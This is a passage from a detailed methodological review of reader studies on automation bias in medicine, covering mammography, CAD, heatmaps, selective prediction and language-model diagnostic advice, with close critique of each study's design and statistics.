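The analysis may have left out one of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, because all three groups' percentages fit 11 mammograms but not 12. If the 11 inexperienced radiologists had each rated 12, they would have made 132 ratings, and no whole number of correct ratings out of 132 rounds to 19.8%. With 11 mammograms, the three percentages correspond to 24 of 121 ratings, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55. Leaving one out would hardly change the conclusions.

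The abstract does not break down the 12 suggestions into those that were too high and those that were too low, so the fall in correct ratings could represent mainly needless biopsies or mainly missed cancers. For suggestions that were too high, it reports an average "degree of bias" of 4.0 among inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 among moderately experienced ones and 1.2 among very experienced ones. More experienced readers therefore seem to have been less swayed by false alarms. The abstract reports no corresponding result for suggestions that were too low.

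The overall percentages also don't show how much protection experience gave. With correct suggestions, all three groups were right about 80% of the time, although the very experienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for about 26 times as long as the inexperienced ones. The suggestions probably lifted the weaker readers to the level of the stronger ones. The 26-point gap between the very experienced and inexperienced groups on mammograms with wrong suggestions may therefore partly reflect a difference in skill that would have existed without AI. There were also only five very experienced readers, and their result of 45.5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 57% after allowing for the variation among them.

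Following the suggestions also may not have been a mistake in reasoning. Inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2. The purported AI was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%. A radiologist who expected to do worse than that alone had a good reason to defer to it, but could still have examined the image and weighed the suggestion against it. The experiment recorded the final category, which does not show whether the radiologist did this.

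Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment, which involved several of the same researchers, has the same ambiguity. Its readers were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong, almost the same contrast as in the first experiment. Overall, they were right in 64% of decisions and the invented AI in 73%, so they would have scored better by copying it every time. When they disagreed with it, they were wrong 70% of the time.

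That experiment had no unaided baseline either. Radiologists who chose not to open the suggestion were right 61% of the time, but they tended to decide correctly without it when breasts were clearly normal or clearly abnormal, so the figure does not show how they would have done on the others. All 92 participants also saw the same mammograms in the same order with the same errors. The close agreement between the two experiments makes a large effect from wrong suggestions more credible, but both may have overestimated it for the same reason.

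### Altered recommendations and heatmaps

Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists at one centre read 200 mammography examinations, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists read each examination three times, with at least a month between readings. They read first unaided, then with AI recommendations, and finally with AI recommendations and heatmaps.

Researchers altered the AI recommendations for 60 examinations (30%). Six radiologists read these examinations in each of the two AI phases, giving 360 readings per phase, half concurrent and half sequential. Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 concurrent readings (36.1%) and abandoned a correct first decision for it in 61 of 180 sequential readings (33.9%). With heatmaps, these counts fell to 32 (17.8%) and 31 (17.2%).

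Neither the 65 nor the 61 takes into account what the radiologists would have decided alone, so the similar counts don't show that it makes little difference when radiologists see the AI output. If readers working alone would have chosen the altered category in 27 of the 180 concurrent readings (15%), the excess error would be 21 percentage points instead of 36. If first decisions were right in 86% of the sequential readings, about 155 readings were at risk, and radiologists switched in about 39% of them.

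The researchers had the unaided readings needed to calculate the excess error, but AuntMinnieEurope reports the rates as simple shares of the altered cases, without subtracting unaided errors on those cases. It gives unaided accuracy only for the examinations with unaltered recommendations, where accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

Every radiologist used the heatmaps last, which is a more serious problem for their apparent benefit. The study's fully crossed design did not balance the order. By the third phase, the radiologists had already read each examination twice. They may have remembered some of them despite the month's gap, become quicker at spotting subtle signs, or learned from the second phase that the recommendations were often doubtful. Any of these could have reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, with or without heatmaps. The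 order could also explain the improvement from 86.2% to 90.1% on the unaltered cases.

Researchers could have separated the effects of practice and heatmaps by letting half the radiologists use heatmaps in the second phase and the other half in the third. They could also have had some radiologists repeat the AI phase without heatmaps. If those radiologists followed wrong recommendations just as often the second time, practice would be an unlikely explanation.

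Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning radiologists to groups with and without heatmaps, and it found no significant difference in diagnostic errors. Readers opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, so a lack of interest does not explain the result. But the 92 participants were split into seven groups of about 13, and each participant saw only eight errors, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Its heatmaps were also drawn by hand and differed from those of a real model. The other experiment had a more favourable result but a weaker comparison. Together, the two leave it uncertain whether heatmaps help readers resist wrong advice.

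Adjustment in Pesapane's statistical model cannot separate the effect of heatmaps from that of practice, because all the radiologists met the conditions in the same order. In the model, the odds of following a wrong recommendation shown first were 44% lower with heatmaps (adjusted odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). The raw counts, 65 of 180 without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them, give an odds ratio of about 0.38, which lies outside that interval. The model may therefore have included other readings or adjusted for something that differed between the phases.

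Six readers are also too few to compare levels of experience. The two least experienced radiologists followed the AI in 25 of their 60 concurrent readings without heatmaps (41.7%), and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). One unusually trusting radiologist could account for this difference of seven readings.

### What fabrication makes possible and what it costs

The main advantage of fabricated errors is that researchers can assign them to cases at random. Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment did not make full use of this, and it seems Dratsch's did not either. Mammography researchers could vary the AI's output for each case, as the prescribing experiment did. They could divide 36 mammograms into three equally difficult sets of 12. Each radiologist would see one set with wrong suggestions, one with correct suggestions and one with a notice that the AI was unavailable. The condition assigned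 to each set would change from one group of radiologists to the next.

With 27 radiologists in three groups of nine, every mammogram would have nine readings in each condition. The researchers could then use the same images to calculate how much correct suggestions help and how much wrong ones harm. Adding 16 mammograms with correct suggestions would keep the share of wrong suggestions at 12 in 40, as in Dratsch's experiment. Each radiologist would read 52 mammograms, two more than in the original.

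Because researchers control the output, they can also change its apparent source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This makes it doubtful that experiments such as Dratsch's show a particular tendency to defer to machines, since the radiologists might have followed a respected colleague just as readily. A faulty AI system is still a practical danger because its output can reach far more clinicians than one mistaken colleague could advise.

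The drawback of this control is that real systems may never make the planted errors. A real model's mistakes tend to share causes, such as dense tissue that hides a mass or a type of scanner that was rare in the training data. Moving categories up or down by one step does not reproduce these patterns. Researchers may put a false reassurance on a tumour that any working system would find, which readers can easily reject, or a false alarm on an image with nothing suspicious in it. They may also choose ambiguous images on which almost any suggestion would be persuasive.

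The setting limits the results too. Rezazade Mehrizi's participants read mammograms on their own computers, where fine details such as tiny calcium deposits are harder to see than on clinical monitors, which may have made them rely more on the suggestions. Sánchez notes that the readings in Dratsch's experiment had no clinical consequences. Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that their study used a single centre, that half its examinations showed cancer, and that its 30% error rate was far above that of a system in clinical use. They present their results as evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists and that this effect can be changed, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

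## Reader studies that use an AI system's own errors

Researchers who select errors that a working product made don't have to guess what a plausible mistake looks like. However, they cannot assign these errors to cases at random, and the cases that a product gets wrong are rarely typical.

### Cancers that computer-aided detection missed

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) applied this approach to older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They borrowed their method from reliability engineering, in which engineers use the failures of a system's parts to predict how often the whole system will fail. They treated the reader and the software as one system and asked how likely a reader was to miss a cancer that the software had missed.

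An earlier British trial could not answer this question because its software, R2 ImageChecker, missed only about 16 of the cancers. The trial's 50 readers each examined 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, with and without the software. On average, the software's marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

Alberdi's team therefore put together a new set of 60 mammograms from the manufacturer's archive. Thirty showed cancer. The software had missed the cancer in 20 of these, leaving nine mammograms unmarked and marking only places away from the cancer on the other 11. To keep readers from noticing how much worse the software performed on this set, the team kept the size of the set, the number of correctly marked cancers and the rate of false prompts close to those in the trial. Twenty readers from the trial then examined the new set with prompts.

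The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial. The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, because they had not planned an unaided condition. They added one afterwards, in which 19 other readers examined the same mammograms without prompts.

| Software output | Cancers | Recalled with prompts | Recalled without prompts | Difference |
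|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Only other places marked | 11 | 53% | 66% | 13 points |
| Nothing marked | 9 | 21% | 46% | 25 points |

Readers with prompts missed 79% of the cancers on unmarked mammograms, compared with 54% for readers without prompts. The difficulty of the cancers therefore accounts for about two thirds of the misses by readers with prompts, and the excess omission is 25 percentage points.

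Part of that excess may come from differences between the two groups of readers, because the researchers could not assign them at random. The unaided readers also recalled more of the correctly marked cancers and more healthy women (14% against 10%), so they may have been more inclined to recall women in general. If that raised their recall rate by nine points for every kind of cancer, the software's failure to mark cancers would account for 16 points instead of 25. This correction is rough, because readers have little room to improve on cancers that nearly everyone finds.

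Alberdi and colleagues also checked whether all the cancers were visible. They showed six senior readers where each one was, and concluded from their comments that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Without these six, readers with prompts recalled 33% of the cancers on unmarked mammograms and readers without prompts recalled 54%, so a gap of 21 points remained. Excluding them may have been too cautious. Four of the six were on unmarked mammograms, and something on those films probably looked suspicious, because the published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled these women about 36% of the time, three times as often as healthy women with unmarked mammograms.

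### Readers whom the prompts helped and hindered

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the original trial to see whether its average result hid benefits and harms that cancelled out. They gave each cancer a difficulty score d, the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They also gave each reader a score s for the ability to tell cancers from healthy cases without prompts:

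s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and one who makes no mistakes scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of recalling a cancer depended on d and s, once for readings with prompts and once for readings without, and subtracted one estimate from the other:

impact(d, s) = P(recall | d, s, with prompts) − P(recall | d, s, without prompts)

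The researchers used a plot of the prompts' impact to decide where to divide the readers and the cancers, then checked the resulting groups against the raw data. Among the 44 less discriminating readers, prompts raised sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most discriminating readers, sensitivity for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The first group gained about 32 correct recalls in nearly 2,000 decisions, and the second lost about 13 in 90.

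The evidence of harm therefore consists of about 13 decisions by six people, in groups that the researchers defined after seeing the plot. The apparent harm could also reflect regression to the mean. Some of the best performers on a test will have been lucky, and they will tend to do worse next time whatever happens in between. The researchers picked out the six readers by their unaided readings, then used those same readings as the baseline for judging the prompts. Working alone, the six recalled 40% of the harder cancers, against 29% for the other 44 readers. A fall of 14.5 points takes them to about 26%, roughly what one would expect if their lead had been luck.

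Povyakalo and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because the readers' ability scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, and sensitivity is part of the ability score, so a lucky unaided session raises both. The trial's 180 mammograms came in three sets of 60, so a better check would be to rank the readers on two sets and measure the effect of prompts on the third, where a fall could not come from having selected lucky readers.

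### Cases that are hard for both the software and the reader

The difficulty scores themselves are more reliable because each is an average over 50 readers. They show that the software and the readers tended to fail on the same cancers. The software correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 harder ones (27%).

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, explain why such an overlap matters. Software that checks for overlooked cancers is a form of redundancy, like a backup pump, and a backup is most useful when it fails on different occasions from the thing it backs up. For each cancer, let h be the probability that a reader working alone misses it and m the probability that the software misses it. If neither influences the other, the share of cancers that both miss is:

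P(both miss) = mean of h × mean of m + covariance of h and m

The covariance is positive when cancers that are hard for readers are usually hard for the software too. In the trial, the 44 less discriminating readers missed about 10% of the easier cancers and 71% of the harder ones, or 25% overall. Counted the same way, the software missed 19 of 60, or 32%. If difficulty for the readers were unrelated to difficulty for the software, about 8% of the cancers would be missed by both. But 11 of the software's 19 misses were among the harder cancers, which raises that share to about 14%, assuming the cancers it missed were otherwise typical of their group.

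On the same assumption, these readers would have missed 45% of the cancers that the software missed, even without seeing its output. If a researcher filled a test set with the software's misses, the readers' unaided miss rate would therefore be 20 percentage points higher than for cancers in general. The overlap also means that a low excess error is not always good for patients. If readers would have missed nearly all the same cancers alone, wrong output can add few errors, but the software also fails to catch the cancers that readers miss.

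However, the overlap is only partial, and it probably differs between products. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, which examined cases that had led to a biopsy, concludes that current AI may miss cancers that radiologists detect. Automation bias can do the most damage on these cancers, because a reader working alone would probably have found them.

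### A commercial AI in British breast screening

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared the same readers with and without a current AI product. This is the eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with software from Lunit. The software had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It had raised false alarms on 14 healthy women and correctly left another six unmarked. The reference standard was biopsy or three years of follow-up.

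| AI output | Mammograms | Median correct without AI | Median correct with AI | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 14 | 71% | 39% | +32 points |
| False alarm | 14 | 21% | 39% | −18 points |

With 14 mammograms of each kind, these medians correspond to a typical reader finding 10 of the cancers Lunit missed without AI and five or six with it. Both changes were statistically significant. Readers without AI found a median of 71% of the cancers Lunit missed, so there was ample room for its errors to reduce their accuracy.

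In the round with AI, a typical reader recalled about 61% of the healthy women whose mammograms carried a false prompt. Readers working alone recalled about 79% of the same women, so the excess commission was negative. These mammograms evidently contained something that looked like cancer to people as well as to the software. A researcher who had run only the round with AI could have reported a severe problem with commission errors.

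Readers may have done better with false prompts because many of those prompts had low scores. Lunit's software scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100, and in this study it displayed every region that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one healthy woman's mammogram with three prompts, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. The study counts this output as a false alarm, yet a reader who sees a score of 10 or 35 out of 100 may well take it as a sign that cancer is unlikely. With a higher threshold, the software would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. When a product gives graded scores, which of its outputs count as errors therefore depends partly on the chosen threshold.

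Readers may also have been less willing to recall women in general in the second round. That would explain the improvement on false alarms and part of the fall in recalls for cancers the AI did not mark. A similar pattern appeared in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another reader study with a high share of cancers, where AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. If a general reluctance to recall accounted for 18 points in Taib's study, only 14 of the 32 points would remain for the effect of a missing prompt. Recalls for the 26 correctly marked cancers could help test this, because a general reluctance would reduce them too, unless the correct prompts made up for it.

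False alarms can mislead readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's false alarms fell on harmless variations in the blood vessels, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated the scans on which the AI raised false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Taib's readers were mostly very experienced, so the two results are compatible, but nine readers in three groups are too few to establish how much experience protects readers from such errors.

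### What eye tracking adds

Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether readers had overlooked the cancers on unmarked mammograms or had noticed something and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Better search habits would help only readers who had overlooked the cancer.

Eye tracking can help distinguish these explanations. A device in front of the screen shines infrared light at the reader's eyes, and a camera uses the reflections to calculate where the reader is looking. Researchers then count fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one place.

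On the cancers that the AI missed, Taib's readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it (p = 0.03), a fall of about 6%. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for mammograms without prompts, that is 11 fixations instead of nearly 12. On false alarms, fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The study's abstract gives these durations for false alarms, but AuntMinnie reports them for the missed cancers.

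Losing less than one fixation seems unlikely, by itself, to cut the number of cancers found almost in half. The lead author, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), nevertheless interprets the change as reduced search effort that led to undetected lesions. Pesapane goes further in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". That claim is too strong, because a missing fixation matters much only if it would have landed on the tumour, and a rate for the whole image does not show where it would have landed. Researchers could report how many of the missed cancers each reader never looked at, with and without AI. If readers looked at most of these cancers but still did not recall the women, poor search would not be the main problem.

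*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) measured gaze on the cancers directly but did not select cases for AI errors. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, unaided and with AI. The probability that a reader rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case (the area under the curve) rose from 0.93 unaided to 0.97 with AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

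With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, compared with 11.1% without AI) and spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds, compared with 4.4). Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search. The readers also did better with AI, so a narrower search is not in itself a sign of automation bias. It saves effort when the AI has marked the right place but is dangerous when the cancer is somewhere else.

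A test set not selected for AI errors usually contains too few of them to show that danger. If the software had missed 8 of the 75 cancers in Gommers's study, and readers' sensitivity for those eight had been 32 percentage points lower with AI, that would have reduced overall sensitivity by only 3.4 points. Better detection of the other 67 cancers could easily have hidden the loss. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers accepts that overreliance on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but argues that the risk is relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. That performance is a good reason to expect few AI errors, but it does not show that readers will catch them.

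Gaze data can be incomplete. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest radiographs with three radiologists, kept a case only if the tracker had captured more than half of the gaze in both sessions. It lost more data from two of the radiologists, especially in the second session. Such losses could create or hide a change as small as 6%. The share of cancers may also affect how readers search. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) raises this possibility for Gommers's study, in which readers could reasonably expect cancer on half the mammograms.

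### Reading order and the choice of errors

All of Taib's readers, like Pesapane's, worked without AI first and with it later. Practice and memory could therefore have contributed to the improvement on false alarms, but they probably don't explain why readers found fewer cancers. The original CAD trial avoided this problem by randomising which condition each reader met first, but readers who begin with AI may remember its marks when they later read alone.

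Regression to the mean is less of a threat to Taib's main result than to Povyakalo's, because Taib's team chose cases by the software's errors, not by how well readers had done on them in the first round. It would still affect a switching rate, which is the share of the cancers a reader found in the first round that the same reader missed in the second, because readers often make different decisions on the same case. In the CAD trial, readers' decisions on the same mammogram differed between the two conditions about 28% of the time, even though the prompts had no significant effect on average.

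Researchers also have to decide which of the product's errors to use. Alberdi's team took theirs from the archive that the manufacturer had used to train the software. Software generally does best on the images it was trained on, so the cancers it still missed were probably unusual. The senior readers judged five of the six apparently invisible cancers to be on films of poor technical quality. Another team might instead choose misses that look obvious in hindsight, because they make a striking demonstration. Readers working alone would find most of those cancers, so the AI's output could reverse more correct decisions, which may produce a larger excess error.

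A baseline shows how hard the chosen cases are, but it doesn't make them representative of the product's errors. To get a representative set, researchers need to use every error from a series of consecutive patients, or a random sample of those errors, and report how many they left out and why. They also need enough errors, because with 14 missed cancers, each one changes a reader's sensitivity by about seven percentage points. AuntMinnie describes Taib's experiment as a pilot study, and Taib's team acknowledges that it used one vendor's software and readers with little experience of AI.

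Selected errors are also specific to one version of a product. Alberdi and colleagues made sure the same software version had processed both their films and the trial's, because the manufacturer had released at least two newer versions in the meantime. In an editorial on Taib's study, which Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers may overlook changes in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

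## Written cases and simulated wards

Many clinical decisions involve no image, or involve one as only part of the evidence. Researchers test these decisions with written vignettes or simulated hospital wards. A history takes longer to judge than a mammogram, so each clinician usually sees just a few cases, and researchers compensate by recruiting more clinicians. *Do as AI say*, an online experiment with physicians, used eight cases so that enough participants would finish.

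### Assigning people to conditions

In the mammography experiments, the same readers often judged the same images with and without AI. Written cases suit that design poorly because a striking history is easy to remember. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then diagnosed them again the same day with help from a language model. Some of any improvement could come from thinking about each case twice. One condition can also affect the next, which researchers call carry-over. A physician who has just caught the AI in a mistake may distrust it on later cases, and one who has relied on it may search less carefully after the researchers switch it off.

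Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning each clinician to a single condition. Nobody sees a case twice, and the groups differ in skill only by chance. The cost is that differences between clinicians no longer cancel out. If the groups are equal in size and everyone judges the same number of cases per condition, the ratio of clinicians needed is:

clinicians needed with separate groups ÷ clinicians needed when each serves in both conditions = 2 ÷ (1 − ρ)

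Here ρ is the correlation between a clinician's scores in the two conditions. If ρ is 0.5, a comparison that needs 40 clinicians when each serves in both conditions needs 160 when each serves in only one. The 160 make twice as many judgements in total as the 40 would, so each judgement adds less precision to the result.

### Biased predictions with and without explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, combined the two approaches. Every clinician first judged some cases without AI, then saw a randomly assigned kind of AI output. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they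 rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

The researchers assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. Six of the nine vignettes included predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one, which errs in the same way for a certain kind of patient.

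Clinicians were right in about 73% of their assessments without AI. With biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of explanations ran from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so explanations could still undo more than half of the 11-point drop, but they are very unlikely to undo all of it.

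The explanations highlighted areas of the X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood such an explanation had good reason to ignore the prediction. Clinicians may have overlooked the explanations, or looked at them without realising what they implied, and a final diagnosis doesn't show which.

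Written explanations may be easier to check against a patient's history than a coloured patch on an X-ray. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians were better at correcting a language model's errors when the model set out its reasoning. Researchers can also plant errors in the explanation and leave the recommendation unchanged. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the stated reasons for the AI's insulin doses in 10 cases without telling the physicians. If physicians trust a dose just as much when the stated reasons make no sense, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and paying little attention to its content.

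### When the AI withholds its prediction

Another proposed remedy is selective prediction, in which a system hides outputs that are likely to be wrong and leaves the clinician to decide alone. Engineers usually evaluate it by simulation. They collect decisions from clinicians and the AI separately, then use the clinician's unaided answer wherever the AI would abstain. This assumes that clinicians who know the AI has abstained decide just as they would if there were no AI.

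Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They wrote vignettes about 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses. A trained model scored every patient from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, which gave 135 predictions. The analysis covers 28 of these predictions, from 23 patients, and about 90% of the 28 were wrong.

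Each clinician judged three patients without AI, then six with it. Three of the six had at least one prediction among the 28. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each of the 28, and saw the other predictions as normal. For each patient, the clinicians gave their diagnoses and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

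Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones for realism. A system in real use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians react to an abstention, regardless of how a system decides when to abstain.

| On the 28 predictions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
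|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Showing the predictions raised the rate of missed treatments (omissions) by 10 percentage points and of unneeded treatments (commissions) by 15. With the predictions withheld, unneeded treatments were only one point higher, but missed treatments were still 11 points higher. That rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the remaining seven-point loss in treatment accuracy was not.

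These figures are estimates from separate statistical models rather than raw proportions of decisions, so the overall error rate with withheld predictions, 45%, can be higher than the rates of both missed and unneeded treatments. Each condition had roughly 460 to 490 decisions, but they all concerned the same 28 combinations of patient and disease, so the confidence intervals are wide (31% to 53% for missed treatments with withheld predictions).

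The evidence is weaker for diagnosis, the preregistered primary outcome. Withholding the predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not significant. False diagnoses fell by the same seven percentage points, so clinicians may have become more reluctant to diagnose anything when the AI abstained. That cannot fully explain the missed treatments, because unneeded treatments did not fall.

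The order of the cases is another concern because everyone judged the patients without AI first. Missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups, and fatigue or haste late in the survey could have contributed to both increases. Clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases when the AI was right, which is evidence against a general decline, although the correct predictions may have masked one. A third group that worked without AI throughout would show whether performance declined over the survey even without AI. Random assignment supports comparing the two groups with AI, but Jabbour and colleagues report significance tests only against the cases without AI.

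Clinicians may have read an abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. To prevent this, the researchers required clinicians in the second group to choose the correct meaning of the message from three options before continuing. The correct option stated that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". A clinician could pass this check and still misread an abstention 10 minutes later. Alternatively, the visible predictions may have drawn attention away from the hidden one. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure has an explanation for the breathlessness and may stop looking for pneumonia. Researchers could test this by withholding all three predictions for some patients, so that the screen shows no competing diagnosis.

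When the AI abstained, the share of treatments missed rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that people learn what an abstention means, but the study was too small to test the difference, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

### Absent, silent and abstaining systems

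The result matters for measuring omission errors because a clinician can lack a warning for three reasons. If there is no AI, the clinician knows that they must do the whole search themselves. If an AI has analyzed the case and flagged nothing, that is evidence that nothing is wrong, and good evidence if the system rarely misses disease. If the AI abstains, it gives no assessment, although clinicians may still infer one or conclude that the case is difficult. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians rated the same cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained than when they worked without it.

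An investigator who treats these conditions as equivalent can get the wrong answer. Clinicians in Jabbour's study missed 42% of treatments when predictions were withheld and 41% when they saw the mostly wrong predictions. If Jabbour's team had used the withheld condition as the baseline, wrong AI output would have appeared to cause no omission errors. Compared with the cases without AI, where clinicians missed 31%, the excess was 10 points. A notice that the AI is "unavailable" could distort a baseline in the same way, because it also reminds readers of a system that would normally help them. Simulated evaluations have the opposite weakness. They would have predicted the unaided rate of 31% for the withheld condition, which is 11 points too low.

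Jabbour's experiment did not include a silent system, because the model showed a score whenever it did not abstain. Researchers could compare all the conditions by randomly assigning clinicians to see no AI, an AI that displays only positive findings, an abstention, or an explicit "unlikely" for the same missed disease.

### Wrong advice from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan free-text diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they could choose whether to read. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six vignettes and could also use conventional resources.

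Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the reasoning on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

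The 14-point difference is an average over six vignettes, only three of which contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the vignettes that contained them. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If physicians read 70% of the flawed recommendations, and unread ones had no effect, reading one lowered scores by about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7). This estimate is safer than comparing physicians who consulted ChatGPT with those who did not, because physicians probably consult it more on cases they find hard.

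However, no group worked without AI, so, as in Dratsch's mammography experiment, the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. Sánchez classifies results from trials that lack the necessary comparator as a "signal", which can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it. The trial also included no physicians without AI training, so it shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable but not whether the course made them less so. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover. In a trial this small, a few departures after random assignment could leave the groups unbalanced.

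Other researchers have included an unaided group. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital diagnosed 16 written cases, and half of them saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The AI itself made the errors, omitting the correct diagnosis from its list in eight cases. This design can distinguish the benefit of correct lists from the harm of incorrect ones, though each group had only 11 physicians. A comparison with unaided work also shows when wrong output only cancels a benefit. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but biased output removed much of that gain.

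Errors of omission and commission are also hard to separate in open-ended diagnosis. A physician who accepts a false suggestion of pneumonia when the patient has a blood clot in the lung misses the clot and treats the wrong disease. Both errors come from one decision, and a score for diagnostic reasoning counts them together. Jabbour's team could separate them because clinicians rated the likelihood of each disease and decided on each treatment separately.

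### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In most seeded-error studies, clinicians never learn whether they were right. In practice they sometimes do, and this feedback might teach them to distrust a faulty system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and then saw whether that patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

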